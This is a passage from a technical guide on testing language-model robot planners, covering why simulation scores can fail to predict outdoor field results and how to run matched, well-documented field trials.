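Gradual drift is easy to simulate because the simulator has the robot's true position and can add a growing error to it. A sudden loss of position takes more work, because the team has to insert false returns into the lidar data and run the robot's actual software on them. The team also has to know about the problem first. Few people would have thought to simulate leaves before this incident, though it would be natural afterward to simulate them, and perhaps snow or dust. Simulation is therefore better for testing whether a known problem has been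 fixed than for finding a new one.

### Losing the connection

A lost radio link ended another run of the red-houses mission. Because SPINE replans after each action, a robot without a link cannot get its next step, even if its sensors and motors still work.

In a simulation, the program that queries the model usually runs on a computer with a stable internet connection, which the simulated robot's position does not affect. Outdoors, a plan that sends the robot behind a hill might cut off its connection, but SPINE's map does not include radio coverage, so the model cannot take it into account.

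Weak radio coverage is one of the easier omissions to correct. Before the trial, someone can carry one of the robot's radios around the site and record the signal strength. The simulator can then block or delay queries to the model wherever the signal was weak. The radios that Cladera and colleagues used already report signal strength, and their robots use it to decide when to exchange data. The simulation would also show what the robot does when it cannot reach the model. Ravichandran and colleagues recommend that a robot be able to return to radio coverage by itself, and a team can test that behaviour hundreds of times in simulation before it risks a robot.

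A signal survey does not fully capture radio coverage, because coverage also depends on where the team places its relay radios, and a parked truck can change it. Results obtained with relays apply to sites where someone will install them.

A drone that carries map data to a ground robot adds another delay. Cladera and colleagues let their drone fly out of range, collect information and then return to find the ground robot, which plans with an older map in the meantime. A simulator in which both robots always share one map leaves out this delay, but one is easy to add between map updates.

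Outdoor missions also take longer for reasons unrelated to the radio. Dividing average distance by average time gives SPINE's robot a speed of 0.58 metres per second in simulation and 0.20 outdoors. The version that received step-by-step instructions slowed down by almost the same factor, so the language model was probably not responsible. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex sensor input, less precise movement and more obstacles. The simulated and real robots also differed in size. The simulated average is higher than the driving software's stated target speed of 0.5 metres per second, so the settings may have differed too. Whatever the cause, a team should not take its time limits from simulation. Cladera and colleagues' robots run for about 30 minutes on a battery, and a mission that fits comfortably into that time in a simulator may not fit outdoors.

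### Running smaller models on the robot

A planner that runs on the robot does not need the link but must fit on the robot's computer. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, a modern onboard graphics processor has between 5 and 20 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the largest models. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to imitate GPT-4o, a process called distillation. One copy of GPT-4o wrote missions for maps saved from earlier runs, and SPINE with GPT-4o produced the plans that the small model learned from.

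Their offline comparison on eleven instructions also included an untrained version of Llama, which received the same prompt and worked examples as GPT-4o.

| Model | Correct plans out of 11 | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hosted | 11 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 8 | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 1 | 9.2% |

The counts in the middle column follow from the percentages. One in eleven is 9.1%, so the last published figure seems to contain a small rounding error. One instruction was to visit the places that a drone could not see from the air. GPT-4o chose the inside of a building and an area under trees, and planned to map both. The distilled model chose the same two places but added an open field, and ended the mission without mapping any of them. The untrained model planned a trip to a parking lot.

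Eleven short plans are too few to measure precisely how much worse the distilled model is. The comparison dates from 2025, and newer small models may do better. But it shows that tests with a hosted model cannot replace tests with a small one, even when the rest of the software is identical.

The team can easily correct this in simulation by running the same small model there. The simulation should also impose the robot's limits on memory and processing time, since a shortage of either can change how the system behaves. Cladera and colleagues' drone ran out of memory when a mission required it to detect small objects that were hard to see from the air, so they switched to a smaller image-segmentation model, which placed objects less accurately. In the long office-park missions, where the instructions were less specific, the switch led to harder routes for the ground robot and more takeovers.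 A vague instruction could therefore cause driving problems by overloading the drone's memory. The smaller model would not have been needed on a large workstation.

### Starting with an incomplete or incorrect map

Many simulated tests give the planner a complete map. Cladera and colleagues measured the effect of the starting map by running the same mission with three different ones. The instruction was to triage a chemical spill 100 metres away in a given direction. It did not list what to look for, so the planner had to work out that chemical barrels and people were relevant.

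| Starting map | Successful runs | Average distance driven | Time without manual control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 | 54.9 m | 94.6% |
| Built by the drone | 5 of 6 | 104.9 m | 99.3% |
| Full map from satellite images | 3 of 3 | 100.7 m | 99.7% |

Without a map, the robot had to explore, and it never found the spill. Cladera and colleagues also found that, without a map, it succeeded less often as the goal moved farther away, and conclude that the language-model planner could not explore robustly. The robot drove about as far with the drone's map as with the full map, which suggests that the drone had found efficient routes.

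The number of runs is small. If the map had made no difference, the chance that all five successes in the first two rows would fall among the six runs with the drone's map is 6 in 126, or about 5%. This is reasonable evidence that a map helps on this mission. Three successes in three runs with the full map, compared with five in six with the drone's map, is no evidence that the full map is better.

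Ravichandran and colleagues tested the effect of missing map data more directly. They gave the same instruction to SPINE and to a version without the plan validator, deleted random parts of the prior map, and averaged the results over four trials. The validator made a bigger difference as they deleted more of the map. Without it, the language model invented connections between places and proposed goals that the robot could not reach.

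That test only deletes parts of a map, so it shows how well the validator handles gaps but little about how the system handles mistakes in the map. An invented connection is easy to catch because it is not in the map. Real prior maps also contain false connections, which pass the validator's check. In SPINE's outdoor trials, trees hid parts of the site from the satellite, and the map did not line up exactly with the site, so some edges ran through a building.

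The prior map also helped keep the robot away from ditches it could not detect. A simulation with flat ground would underestimate the map's value, and one that deletes parts of the map at random should also make the ditches dangerous.

A simulator can reproduce map errors well because it holds the true layout and can give the planner a damaged copy. The team can delete parts of the map, add false connections, shift the whole map by a few metres, or add a fence to the simulated site after the map is made. Judging by the drone's record, about one false connection in ten is a reasonable starting rate. It would be even better to use the actual satellite map of the planned site with a recent scan of the ground, so that the planner is tested on the errors the robot will meet.

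### What a benchmark episode assumes

A test may also leave things out because its task is too narrow. *X-Nav Technical Report* argues this about vision-and-language navigation, in which a robot uses its camera to follow written directions. On one standard benchmark, success rates rose from 37% to above 70% within two years, and on another, the best system now matches the human success rate. Yet among published runs on real robots, those that report a route length cover only a few tens of metres.

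The report's explanation lists assumptions that hold in a benchmark episode but fail when its humanoid walks from an office lobby to a shop in another building.

| | Benchmark episode | Mission on the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 10 to 15 metres inside one building | About 100 metres, from indoors to outdoors |
| Scene | A scan | The site itself, with open ground and buildings tens of metres away |
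| Camera | Simulated, at a fixed height | Moves as the robot walks |
| Movement | Every step happens exactly as commanded | A step can differ from the command |
| Surroundings | Nothing else moves | People, carts and cars cross the path |
| Success | Stopping within 3 metres of the goal | Arriving at the shop's entrance |

Some of these assumptions can compound each other. If the robot moves less than commanded, the camera ends up in a slightly different place, and the model must choose the next step from a view that may not have appeared in its training data. The standard training routes show only correct behaviour, so the model has had little training in recovering from errors. The three-metre rule can then hide the failure, because the robot may stop close to the shop without reaching the door.

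The same research group put some of this back into its own simulator. For benchmark scores, the simulator only moves a camera from one position to the next. When the group collects or checks data for its own robot, it can plan routes wide enough for the robot and send the commands through a simulated version of its walking controller. The group also builds digital twins of the places where the robot will work. In one of them, extra training on the model's own mistakes raised its success rate from 40% to 80%.

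The list is a useful check on any simulated test, but it is incomplete for outdoor missions. It omits communications, although the humanoid depended on a network to send its camera images to a remote computer. It also omits outdated maps, since the humanoid had no map, and ground that the robot cannot cross. SPINE encountered all three problems. A team should therefore write such a list for its own missions, starting with the conditions in its reliability claim and marking each one that its simulator leaves out.

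### How length multiplies the omissions

The difference between a 10-metre episode and a 1,200-metre mission would matter even if nothing else changed. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the mission, their success rates multiply, as in the earlier example of seven subtasks. For *n* steps that each succeed with probability *p*,

P(mission) = pⁿ

A planner that succeeds at 98% of steps completes an 8-step mission 85% of the time and a 30-step mission 55% of the time. To complete 90% of missions, it needs a success rate per step of 98.7% over 8 steps and 99.65% over 30. The latter means reducing failures from 1 in 50 steps to about 1 in 285. A small fault that the simulator omits, such as a link that drops once every hundred steps, can therefore go unnoticed in short simulated runs and still decide the outcome of long missions.

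Liang and colleagues observed a similar decline in simulation when they gave their walking robot up to five goals in a row. By the fifth goal, a robot that treated each goal as a new task had failed in 39% of runs, compared with 21% for one that remembered the places it had already seen. If every goal were equally hard, these figures would correspond to success rates of 91% and 95% per goal, so a modest gain on each goal almost halved the failures by the end. When the researchers raised the maximum path length to each goal from 15 to 20 metres, the success rate of the robot with memory over all five goals fell from 79% to 65%.

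The formula is only a rough guide to real missions, because steps are rarely independent. Some failures are recoverable. When SPINE finds a road blocked, it deletes the edge and tries another route. If it could recover from half of its failures, a success rate of 98% per step would become 99%, and a 30-step mission would succeed 74% of the time instead of 55%. Steps were also not independent in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, because the robot remembered what it learned on the way to one goal, which helped it reach the next.

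Other problems become more likely as the mission goes on. Position errors build up, and the robot may move farther from its radio. Suppose that the chance of failure is 0.1% at the first step, 0.2% at the second, and so on. A mission of 8 steps would then succeed 96% of the time. A team extrapolating from these missions with a constant failure rate per step would predict 87% success for 30 steps, but the true figure would be 63%. Before a team extrapolates from short simulated missions to long ones, it should therefore check whether failures become more frequent with each step or with distance from the start. It should also simulate at least some missions as long as those it plans to run outdoors.

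## Checking whether simulation scores predict field results

Measuring the gap between simulation and field results requires a matched comparison, in which only the setting differs. A list of what the simulator leaves out gives reasons to expect a gap but doesn't show how large it is. If a planner completed 19 of 20 missions in a simulated copy of an office park and 12 of the same 20 in the park itself, its developers would have good reason to attribute the drop to the setting. If they had also changed the robot, they couldn't tell which change caused the drop.

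Matched comparisons seem to be uncommon for language-model robots. The teams that built SPINE, SPINE-HT (the Pennsylvania group's planner for robot teams) and an outdoor search robot from 2023 all published scores from both simulation and the field, but each used different robots in the two settings. The survey by Li and colleagues gives a reason to be cautious about simulation scores, concluding that success rates on text-based tests of software agents are poor predictors of how robot teams perform. In one of its examples, which involved no physical robots, GPT-4 had to plan collision-free paths for eight agents. It did well on an empty grid, but adding walls cut its success rate to 20% on a map with rooms and to zero in a maze.

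### A matched design from indoor navigation

In *Arena-Bench*, Kästner, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2022) compared planners in simulation and reality using a design that outdoor teams could copy. They mapped their 16-by-7-metre robotics laboratory and built a simulated copy from the map. They sent a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, through the same scenarios in both places while people walked across its path. Each planner ran each scenario 15 times in the laboratory and 15 times in simulation. These planners steer around obstacles and take no language instructions. TEB and DWA follow conventional algorithms, while ROSNAV had learned by trial and error in a simulator.

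ROSNAV's collision and success rates in the laboratory were almost the same as in simulation. TEB transferred less well. It tends to reverse when someone approaches, and the real robot reversed much farther than the simulated one, which made its routes longer and slower. The gap between simulated and real results therefore depended on the planner. A team that measures a ten-point gap for one planner can't subtract ten points from another planner's simulated score.

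With ten moving obstacles, however, the real robots collided less and arrived sooner than the simulated ones. Kästner and colleagues suggest that this was because the people in the laboratory walked more cautiously than the simulated people. The researchers had marked paths on the floor so that people would repeat the simulated movements, but people still varied their speed and behaviour, which probably affected the result. Outdoor weather and traffic would be much harder to match in simulation.

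### Three things a simulation can get right or wrong

A matched comparison can show whether a simulator predicts the right success rate, ranks planners in the right order, and identifies the missions on which a planner will fail. A simulator may do well on one of these and badly on another.

Suppose that three planners score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 60%, 50% and 40% in the field. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which for simulated scores *s* and field scores *f* is

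r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(fᵢ − f̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²)

where the bars mark averages. Both sets of scores lie 10, 0 and −10 points from their averages, so r = 200/200 = 1, a perfect correlation. Yet every simulated score is 30 points too high. A team choosing between the planners would pick the right one, but a team that promised a customer 90% would be badly wrong.

Simulated scores can also be close to the field scores but in the wrong order. If the simulated scores are 52%, 50% and 48% and the corresponding field scores are 48%, 50% and 52%, no simulated score is off by more than four points, but the order is reversed and the correlation, r, is −1.

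For the third question, the team has to compare results mission by mission. Here is an invented example for one planner and 40 missions.

| | Fails in the field | Succeeds in the field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The planner succeeds in 75% of missions in simulation and 70% in the field, so simulation closely predicts the overall success rate. It also helps identify hard missions, since 60% of those that fail in simulation also fail in the field, compared with 20% of the others. But half of the field failures (6 of 12) occur on missions that the planner completed in simulation, so a team that used simulation to decide which missions were safe to attempt would not have predicted those six failures.

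### Success rates in simulation and in the field

SPINE succeeded in 94.3% of its simulated missions and 100% of its outdoor ones, but this difference does not show that simulation underestimates field performance. The only simulated failures that Ravichandran and colleagues describe came from the mission with two radio towers, which they did not run outdoors. Without that mission, both rates would apparently be 100%, so the difference may come entirely from the choice of missions.

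Real terrain and sensors could still have made the outdoor missions harder, even though the score was lower in simulation. The outdoor trials also used a smaller site, shorter missions and a smaller robot. If the smaller site made the missions easier by as much as real terrain and sensors made them harder, the two effects would cancel out. The researchers think the size of the simulated site probably explains the lower score there.

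It is also unclear what the percentages count. The team ran each mission between one and three times, which allows at most nine simulated runs and six outdoor runs. A success rate that rounds to 94.3% requires at least 35 runs, with 33 successes. The figure may therefore include partial credit for completed subtasks, or the team may have done more runs than its description implies.

The outdoor score also includes help from a person. The researchers report one takeover "for each experiment". If this means that one of SPINE's two to six outdoor runs needed a takeover, its unaided success rate was between 50% and 83%. Counting only unaided runs as successes would then make outdoor performance worse than simulated performance instead of better.

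The result is clearer for time, which simulation underestimated by a factor of almost three. At its simulated speed, SPINE's robot would have covered the average outdoor distance of 224 metres in 385 seconds, but it took 1,126 seconds. The change of robot may account for part of the difference.

SPINE-HT's simulation and field scores are closer together and come from more missions. Ravichandran and colleagues simulated 24 missions in three categories and report success rates of 100%, 75% and 100%. If each category had eight missions, which would fit these percentages, 22 of the 24 missions succeeded, or 92%. The success rate in the field was 87.5%.

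The researchers do not state how many field missions the 87.5% figure covers. They ran "a total of 16 real-world experiments" and also report field results for an expert who gave the robots step-by-step instructions. If the 16 include the expert's runs, SPINE-HT may have had only eight, and 87.5% would mean seven out of eight. But 14 out of 16 is more likely, because their list of real-world missions has 16 different pairs of mission and robot team. Eight runs would be much weaker evidence than 16.

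Here too, the simulated and field missions differed. In simulation, every robot was a Clearpath Warthog, and the instructions gave individual robots different traits, such as a heavy load that slowed one down. The field teams combined wheeled robots, a four-legged Spot and a drone, which physically differed in speed, sensors and the ground they could cross. The field missions also needed more subtasks, four to nine compared with three to seven in simulation, though some of their instructions were quite direct ("Inspect two regions").

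Some measures of the planning itself were strikingly similar in the two settings.

| SPINE-HT | Simulation (average of three categories) | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks used, relative to the expert | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Subtasks given to the best robot | 87% | 81% |
| Text processed per planning step, in tokens | 4,800 | 4,700 |

This agreement would make sense if simulation predicts the language model's output better than it predicts the robot's actions. But the missions and robots differed, so the agreement could be a coincidence. A matched comparison would be worth running, because if the agreement held, a team could rely on simulation for the planning and concentrate its field trials on perception and driving.

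### The order of planners

Many teams use simulation only to choose between planners, so the planners' ranking matters more to them than the success rates. In SPINE's outdoor tests, all three planners scored 100%, so success rates cannot show whether simulation ranked them correctly. The planners differed more in time and distance. One of the two comparison planners received step-by-step instructions, and the other had to map the whole site before it could plan.

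| | Time, simulation | Time, outdoors | Distance, simulation | Distance, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 523 s | 1,035 s | 292 m | 202 m |
| SPINE | 537 s | 1,126 s | 312 m | 224 m |
| Full map first | 1,245 s | 3,701 s | 677 m | 571 m |

The order is the same in every column, but this is an easy test because a robot that has to map the whole site first will take longer almost anywhere. The size of the gap was less predictable. That robot took 2.3 times as long as SPINE in simulation and 3.3 times as long outdoors. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the scale of the environment, but the outdoor site was smaller than the simulated one.

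Another study, *Reasoning about the Unseen for Efficient Outdoor Object Navigation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found that planners ranked in the same order by success rate in simulation and in the real world. Robots searched for targets ranging from a named object to "somewhere to take a nap". The proposed planner uses one language model to predict what lies in each possible direction and another to score how likely that direction is to lead to the goal. A simpler planner scores the directions without these predictions. The robot was a drone in simulation and a four-legged Unitree Go1 in the real world.

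| | Simulated drone | Real four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success, simpler planner | 6% | 10% |
| Success, new planner | 51% | 60% |
| Time-adjusted score, simpler planner | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Time-adjusted score, new planner | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their planner transfers smoothly from simulation to reality and performs equally well in both. The evidence for this is weak. They do not report the number of field runs, and all the field success rates are multiples of 10%, so there may have been as few as ten runs per planner. The planners' success rates were also 45 points apart in simulation, so even a crude simulator would probably have ranked them correctly. Developers more often have to choose between prompts with close scores, such as 80% and 83%, and neither study tests whether simulation can predict which of two such prompts will do better in the field.

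The time-adjusted score accounts for search time, which the success rate leaves out. It multiplies the success rate by the average share of the 30-minute limit remaining, so dividing the score by the success rate gives that share. The share was about 82% for the simulated drone and 40% for the real robot, which means an average search took roughly 5 minutes in simulation and 18 in the field. The researchers attribute the difference to the real robot's slower speed.

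SPINE-HT might have provided a better test of whether simulation and field trials rank planners in the same order, since its simulated experiments also included a baseline, the simpler language-model planner COHERENT. But Ravichandran and colleagues did not run COHERENT in the field, where they compared SPINE-HT only with the expert.

Even two simulations can rank the same models differently. *X-Nav Technical Report* compares two versions of a humanoid's navigation model, one that outputs movements and one that outputs a point to walk to. The version that outputs a point scores higher on one standard benchmark (70.5% to 66.1%) but lower on another (60.9% to 64.3%). For any real site where the two versions perform differently, one of these benchmarks would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

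### Measures of predictive value

Research on indoor navigation and robot arms has produced several ways of measuring how well simulation predicts reality. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) introduced the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). The researchers made a virtual replica of a real space and tested the same navigation methods in both, using simulated agents in the replica and a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot in the real space. The task was to reach a given point. The SRCC is the Pearson correlation between the methods' simulated and real scores.

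For success rates, the SRCC was only 0.18 at first, so a better score in the simulator was a poor predictor of better performance on the robot. This was largely because the trained agents had learned to exploit the simulator by sliding along walls they hit. Some of their routes depended on this sliding, but real robots get stuck when they hit a wall. The researchers raised the SRCC to 0.844 by changing the simulator's settings.

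An off-the-shelf language model has not been trained in the simulator, so it is less likely to have learned to exploit the simulator's flaws. But a small model trained on simulated missions could learn to exploit them, and developers could do so unintentionally by adjusting a prompt until its simulated score goes up. For example, if the simulator lets a robot scrape past a fence, a prompt that sends the robot through narrow gaps would score higher.

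Correlation also treats all ranking mistakes alike, or nearly so, even though some matter more than others. SIMPLER, a 2024 set of simulated tests for robot arms, addresses this with a measure called mean maximum rank violation. If simulation puts two methods in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. The measure takes the largest violation involving each method, then averages these values over all methods; the best possible result is zero.

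Suppose that planners A, B and C succeed in 60%, 58% and 20% of field missions. If simulation wrongly puts B ahead of A, the largest violations for A, B and C are 2, 2 and 0 points, an average of 1.3. If it puts both B and C ahead of A, they are 40, 2 and 40, an average of 27.3. The second mistake could lead a team to choose C over A, even though C fails in 80% of field missions. Like correlation, this measure ignores the level of the scores, so a simulator that overestimates every planner by 30 points can still get zero, the best possible result.

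*MolmoSpaces* (2026), a newer collection of simulated environments and tasks, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real-world scores for picking up objects. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things are also positive but less certain, because fewer real-world runs were available. The real-world scores come from two existing collections of robot results, so the simulated and real tests were not matched. The results suggest that a simulator can rank methods well without copying a particular site.

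A large data set can make such a correlation look more certain than it is. The picking result draws on 752 real-world tasks, but each robot policy contributes only one point to the correlation. A team with three planners has three points, however many missions it runs. Even if simulation scores had no predictive value, they would rank three planners correctly one time in six.

The measures and the practice of running the same code in both settings carry over to outdoor missions, but the measured values don't. A correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects comes from a short task within reach of a robot arm, which isn't affected by the link to a base station or by position errors that build up over a kilometre. The correlation also depends on which methods the researchers compared, since including a few very weak ones tends to raise it. An outdoor team has to measure how well its own simulator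 predicts field results, using planners about as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between.

### The missions on which a planner fails

Simulated and real runs can have similar success rates but fail in quite different ways. Xie and colleagues also report how often the robot reached its target at any point, even if it failed to notice the target and moved on. With their new planner, it did so in 82% of simulated runs and 70% of real ones. Together with the success rates, these figures separate the runs into those that succeeded, those that reached the target but still failed, and those that never reached it.

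| | Simulated drone | Real four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target and stopped | 51% | 60% |
| Reached the target but moved on | 31% | 10% |
| Never reached the target | 18% | 30% |

In simulation, most failures occurred when the robot reached the target but the model that describes the camera images did not recognise it. In the field, three quarters of the failures occurred because the search never reached the target. The simulation results alone would have led a developer to improve target recognition, although improving the search would have helped the real robot more. The exact shares are uncertain because the number of field runs was small and not reported, and the change from a drone to a walking robot may have caused some of the difference.

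SPINE-HT's simulated failures all fell into one category, missions in which the planner had to account for what each robot could do. In one, the planner ignored a rule that robots could communicate only within 30 metres of each other. If simulation predicts field results, missions with such constraints should also fail more often than others in the field. Ravichandran and colleagues do not divide their field results into the same categories, so readers cannot check this against the published rates.

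### Testing in a copy of the site

A digital twin removes one complication from these comparisons because it has the same layout as the real site. *X-Nav Technical Report* describes scanning an office lobby with a handheld device and training a navigation model to reach the vending machines there. One version of the model learned only from correct routes. The other also learned from corrections collected in the twin, where a route planner supplied the right move whenever the model strayed or misjudged when to stop. The report then tests both versions on 100 simulated episodes.

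| Result in the twin | Correct routes only | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ends within 3 m of the goal | 40% | 80% |
| Ends within 3 m and stops by itself | 34% | 78% |
| Ends within 1 m | 28% | 20% |
| Ends within 0.5 m | 13% | 3% |
| Ends in a sustained collision | 52% | 3% |

The corrections doubled the success rate at three metres and almost eliminated the collisions that ended an episode, but they made the model worse at stopping close to its goal. Which version is better depends on the distance that counts as success. If a team used three metres in the twin but required the real robot to stop within reach of the machine, the version that scored lower in the twin could do better in the field, even if the twin were perfect.

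All these results come from simulation. The report also describes the robot crossing the real lobby with the adapted model and reaching the vending machines, but it gives no success rate there and no comparison with the version without corrections. The run shows that the model can work on the robot, but not that the corrections improved its performance outside simulation. The training and test episodes also used the same lobby and target, so the rise from 40% to 80% measures adaptation to one place.

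The team could fill this gap with a fairly small experiment, running both versions in the real lobby from the same starting points and with the same distance criterion as in the twin. If success rates there also rose from about 40% to about 80%, the twin would have predicted both the level and the improvement. If both versions reached the machines equally often, the corrections would mainly have helped the model avoid mistakes that occur only in the twin.

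### A matched comparison for outdoor missions

For a planner like SPINE, the team would scan the outdoor site, simulate the same model of robot it will use in the field, and run the robot's own mapping and driving software in the simulator. Each mission would have the same wording, starting point, prior map and score sheet in both settings. The language model should also be the same. Providers update hosted models, so the team should record the exact version and run the simulated and field missions within a short period.

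A team has to finalize its simulated results before the first field run, because adjusting the simulator afterwards can make it agree with almost any set of field results. Such adjustments are useful, as the rise in SRCC from 0.18 to 0.844 shows, but the team then has to test the adjusted simulator on missions or planners it did not use for tuning.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one simulated run per mission is not enough to estimate how often the planner will fail. With 20 runs per mission, the team can predict a failure rate for each one and choose field missions with both high and low predicted rates. If the planner fails equally often on both kinds in the field, the simulator cannot identify hard missions, even if it predicts the overall success rate accurately.

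SPINE's communications mission would be a good first test. In simulation, the robot stopped after the first damaged tower. This planning mistake did not depend on how realistic the simulated ground was, so it should also occur outdoors. A team could place two mock towers at a real site, give the robot the same instruction and count how often it stops early. If it never did, even this planning mistake would have depended on something about the simulation, perhaps how its map described the towers.

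After the field trials, the team can rerun the simulation with the conditions that actually occurred, such as a parked truck or a stretch without radio coverage. If the planner fails in simulation as it did in the field, the simulator can represent the problem, but the original test did not include it. The team can then add that condition to its standard tests. If the planner still succeeds in simulation, the simulator probably models the sensors, the ground or the robot inaccurately, and adding more scenarios of the same kind will not fix that.

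## Running outdoor trials and finding the cause of each failure

Most published advice on running robot trials comes from research on robot arms. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice on tests of arms that flip pancakes, fold shirts and push bowls. Much of this advice also applies to outdoor missions, but it is harder to follow when a single run can last half an hour and experimenters can't repeat the same weather.

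### The procedure

Before the first run, the team freezes the whole system, including the robot's software, the planner's prompt and the exact version of the language model. Otherwise it may average results from different planners and report them as one planner's. The team will be most tempted to change something right after a failure. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose prompt ends with a list of past mistakes, such as putting an object down after recognising that the information about the table was out of date. Adding to such a list between missions changes the planner being tested. If a dangerous fault forces a change halfway through a trial, the team should start a new series and publish the results of both.

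The published record should identify the model precisely. Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Mission Planning in Precision Agriculture*, do this for a planner that sends a wheeled robot through an orchard. They give the dated version of the model (GPT-4o-2024-05-13), its maximum response length and its temperature (0.2), which controls how random the answers are. A low temperature reduces the variation between answers but does not guarantee the same plan twice.

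For each run, the team records the site, the weather, the light, the traffic and the strength of the radio link along the route. Without these records, it may blame the planner for a failure caused by a change in the surroundings. Such a change can have a drastic effect, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues found with one of their shirt-folding policies. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements, even though it had never failed from two of them before. Because the researchers had used the same arrangements both times, they could suspect the change in the laboratory rather than an unlucky choice of starting positions.

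An outdoor team can't match conditions this closely, so it has to keep records detailed enough to explain differences afterwards. Useful records include wind speed, wet ground, the number of passing vehicles, a photograph of the starting scene and the positions of any objects the team placed.

If the trial compares planners, the team alternates them and picks at random which one goes first. If one planner ran all morning and the other all afternoon, differences in light and traffic could affect the comparison. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), which presents a family of robot-control models from Google, describes running the compared models back-to-back in random order to reduce bias from network delays, worn motors and changing light. Outdoors, even back-to-back runs can start more than half an hour apart, which is long enough for a truck to move, so the team needs many pairs of runs, with the order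 varied.

Conditions can differ between sites. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at several institutions compare pairs of robot policies without standardising the tasks or surroundings. An outdoor team could compare two planners this way, as long as both attempt the same mission at each site on the same day.

If the team is large enough, different people should write the instructions, operate the robot and score the runs, so that one person's knowledge or hopes don't influence the whole result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write the success criteria and someone else apply them, which makes ambiguities easier to spot. In one of their tests, a robot poured ice into a sink but then tipped the cup over on the table. Of the three researchers watching, two considered this a failure and one a success.

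They also recommend that the evaluator not know which policy is running. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, calls an evaluation that made blinded comparisons within the same session the most rigorous so far on real robots. In a field trial, blinding matters most for the safety operator, who might give a colleague's new planner a few extra seconds before stepping in. An operator may still recognise a planner from its route or the wording of its messages. A team of three or four people cannot assign every role to a different person, but it can ask an outsider to score the logs.

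The takeover rules also have to be written down before the trial. For example, the operator might have to take over if the robot comes within half a metre of a ditch, or within two metres of a person without slowing down. Without such rules, a cautious operator will take over more often than a relaxed one, and this may be mistaken for a difference between planners.

During the mission, software logs every input to the language model and every output word for word, with timestamps. It also saves the validator's feedback, the operator's commands and the raw sensor data. Without this record, the team can only guess at the cause of a failure. The team needs the full text rather than a summary because a planner's answer can depend on anything in the mission's history. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests of SPINE-HT, that history reached about 60,000 tokens, which is only a few hundred kilobytes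 of text.

A log is more reliable than the planner's own explanation of why it failed. Lima and colleagues warn that a language model may invent a plausible but incorrect cause if the robot's software does not give it explicit feedback. Their software therefore returns a short diagnosis with each failed action, for instance that the arm could not reach a position.

Finally, the team reports every mission it started, including the ones it aborted. It also reports missions it cancelled before they started, for instance because of rain. Suppose the team starts 20 missions. 14 succeed, 3 fail, and the team aborts the other 3 when the radio stops working. The success rate is 70% of the missions started, but leaving out the aborted ones would raise it to 82%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also recommends documenting retries and human assistance, and deciding in advance when to stop testing so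 that a team cannot end the trial after a lucky streak.

### Repeating the same mission

Suppose a planner attempts ten missions once each and completes seven. It might complete those seven every time and the other three never, or it might have a 70% chance of completing any of the ten. Developers need repeated runs to tell whether they should study the three failed missions or make the planner more consistent.

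The average success rate in the shirt-folding trials obscured large differences between arrangements. The policy that later failed after the reorganisation was run five times from each of five arrangements and succeeded in 72% of runs overall. It succeeded in all 15 runs from three arrangements but in only 3 of 10 from the other two. By contrast, Zuzuárregui and Carpin list a single result for each of eleven mission requests. Their planner handled all five requests that needed no spatial reasoning but only one of the six that did, and its plan for that one was very inefficient. This suggests a real weakness in spatial reasoning, but one result per request cannot show whether the planner would fail a given request every time.

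Lima and colleagues, mostly at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), give examples of how behaviour varies between runs. Their planner uses OpenAI's o3 model to choose one robot action at a time. They adapted it to two robots: Mobipick, which has an arm and works indoors, and Valdemar, which scans plants. Only the Mobipick results include physical tests. The Valdemar experiments ran in simulation, although the abstract describes deployment on two physical robots.

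In one simulated experiment, Valdemar's battery ran low during a scanning mission. The planner repeatedly and correctly sent the robot back to charge, then resumed the mission. But the instructions set no charging target, and the planner stopped charging at 80%, 90% or 100% in different runs. An evaluator who ran only one trial could easily miss this variation. Because the runs were simulated, real weather and worn hardware can't explain it, so the language model is the likely source. On a real farm, a robot that leaves with an 80% charge may fail to return from a route it could finish on a full battery.

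Mobipick followed a similar plan in most runs of "put the multimeter inside the box and bring it to table 2." It occasionally put the box down without checking for free space, and sometimes made unnecessary trips. It usually succeeded despite these problems, so a success rate alone would not reveal them.

The planner also had trouble following instructions. Its prompt specified when to check for outside events, such as an emergency stop, and gave examples. The planner still checked irregularly, sometimes several times in quick succession, and repeated changes to the prompt did not fix this. When a user asked Valdemar to do a somersault, the planner correctly refused but suggested driving patterns that were also impossible.

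The evidence that small prompt changes affect behaviour is less direct. Lima and colleagues often had to repeat safety rules in several parts of the prompt, and the planner still occasionally broke rules in long missions. They do not compare two prompts over the same set of runs, so the size of the effect is unknown. They describe their experiments as proofs of concept and give no failure rates, so evaluators can use the study to decide which behaviours to test for, but not to estimate how common they are.

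Without running more missions, a team can measure how much of the variation comes from the language model by sending it the saved input from one planning step 20 times. Repeating missions in the field shows the variation of the whole system. Before each repeat, the team has to restore the prior map, clear the planner's history and put any moved objects back. Otherwise the later runs may be easier than the first.

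### What a takeover hides

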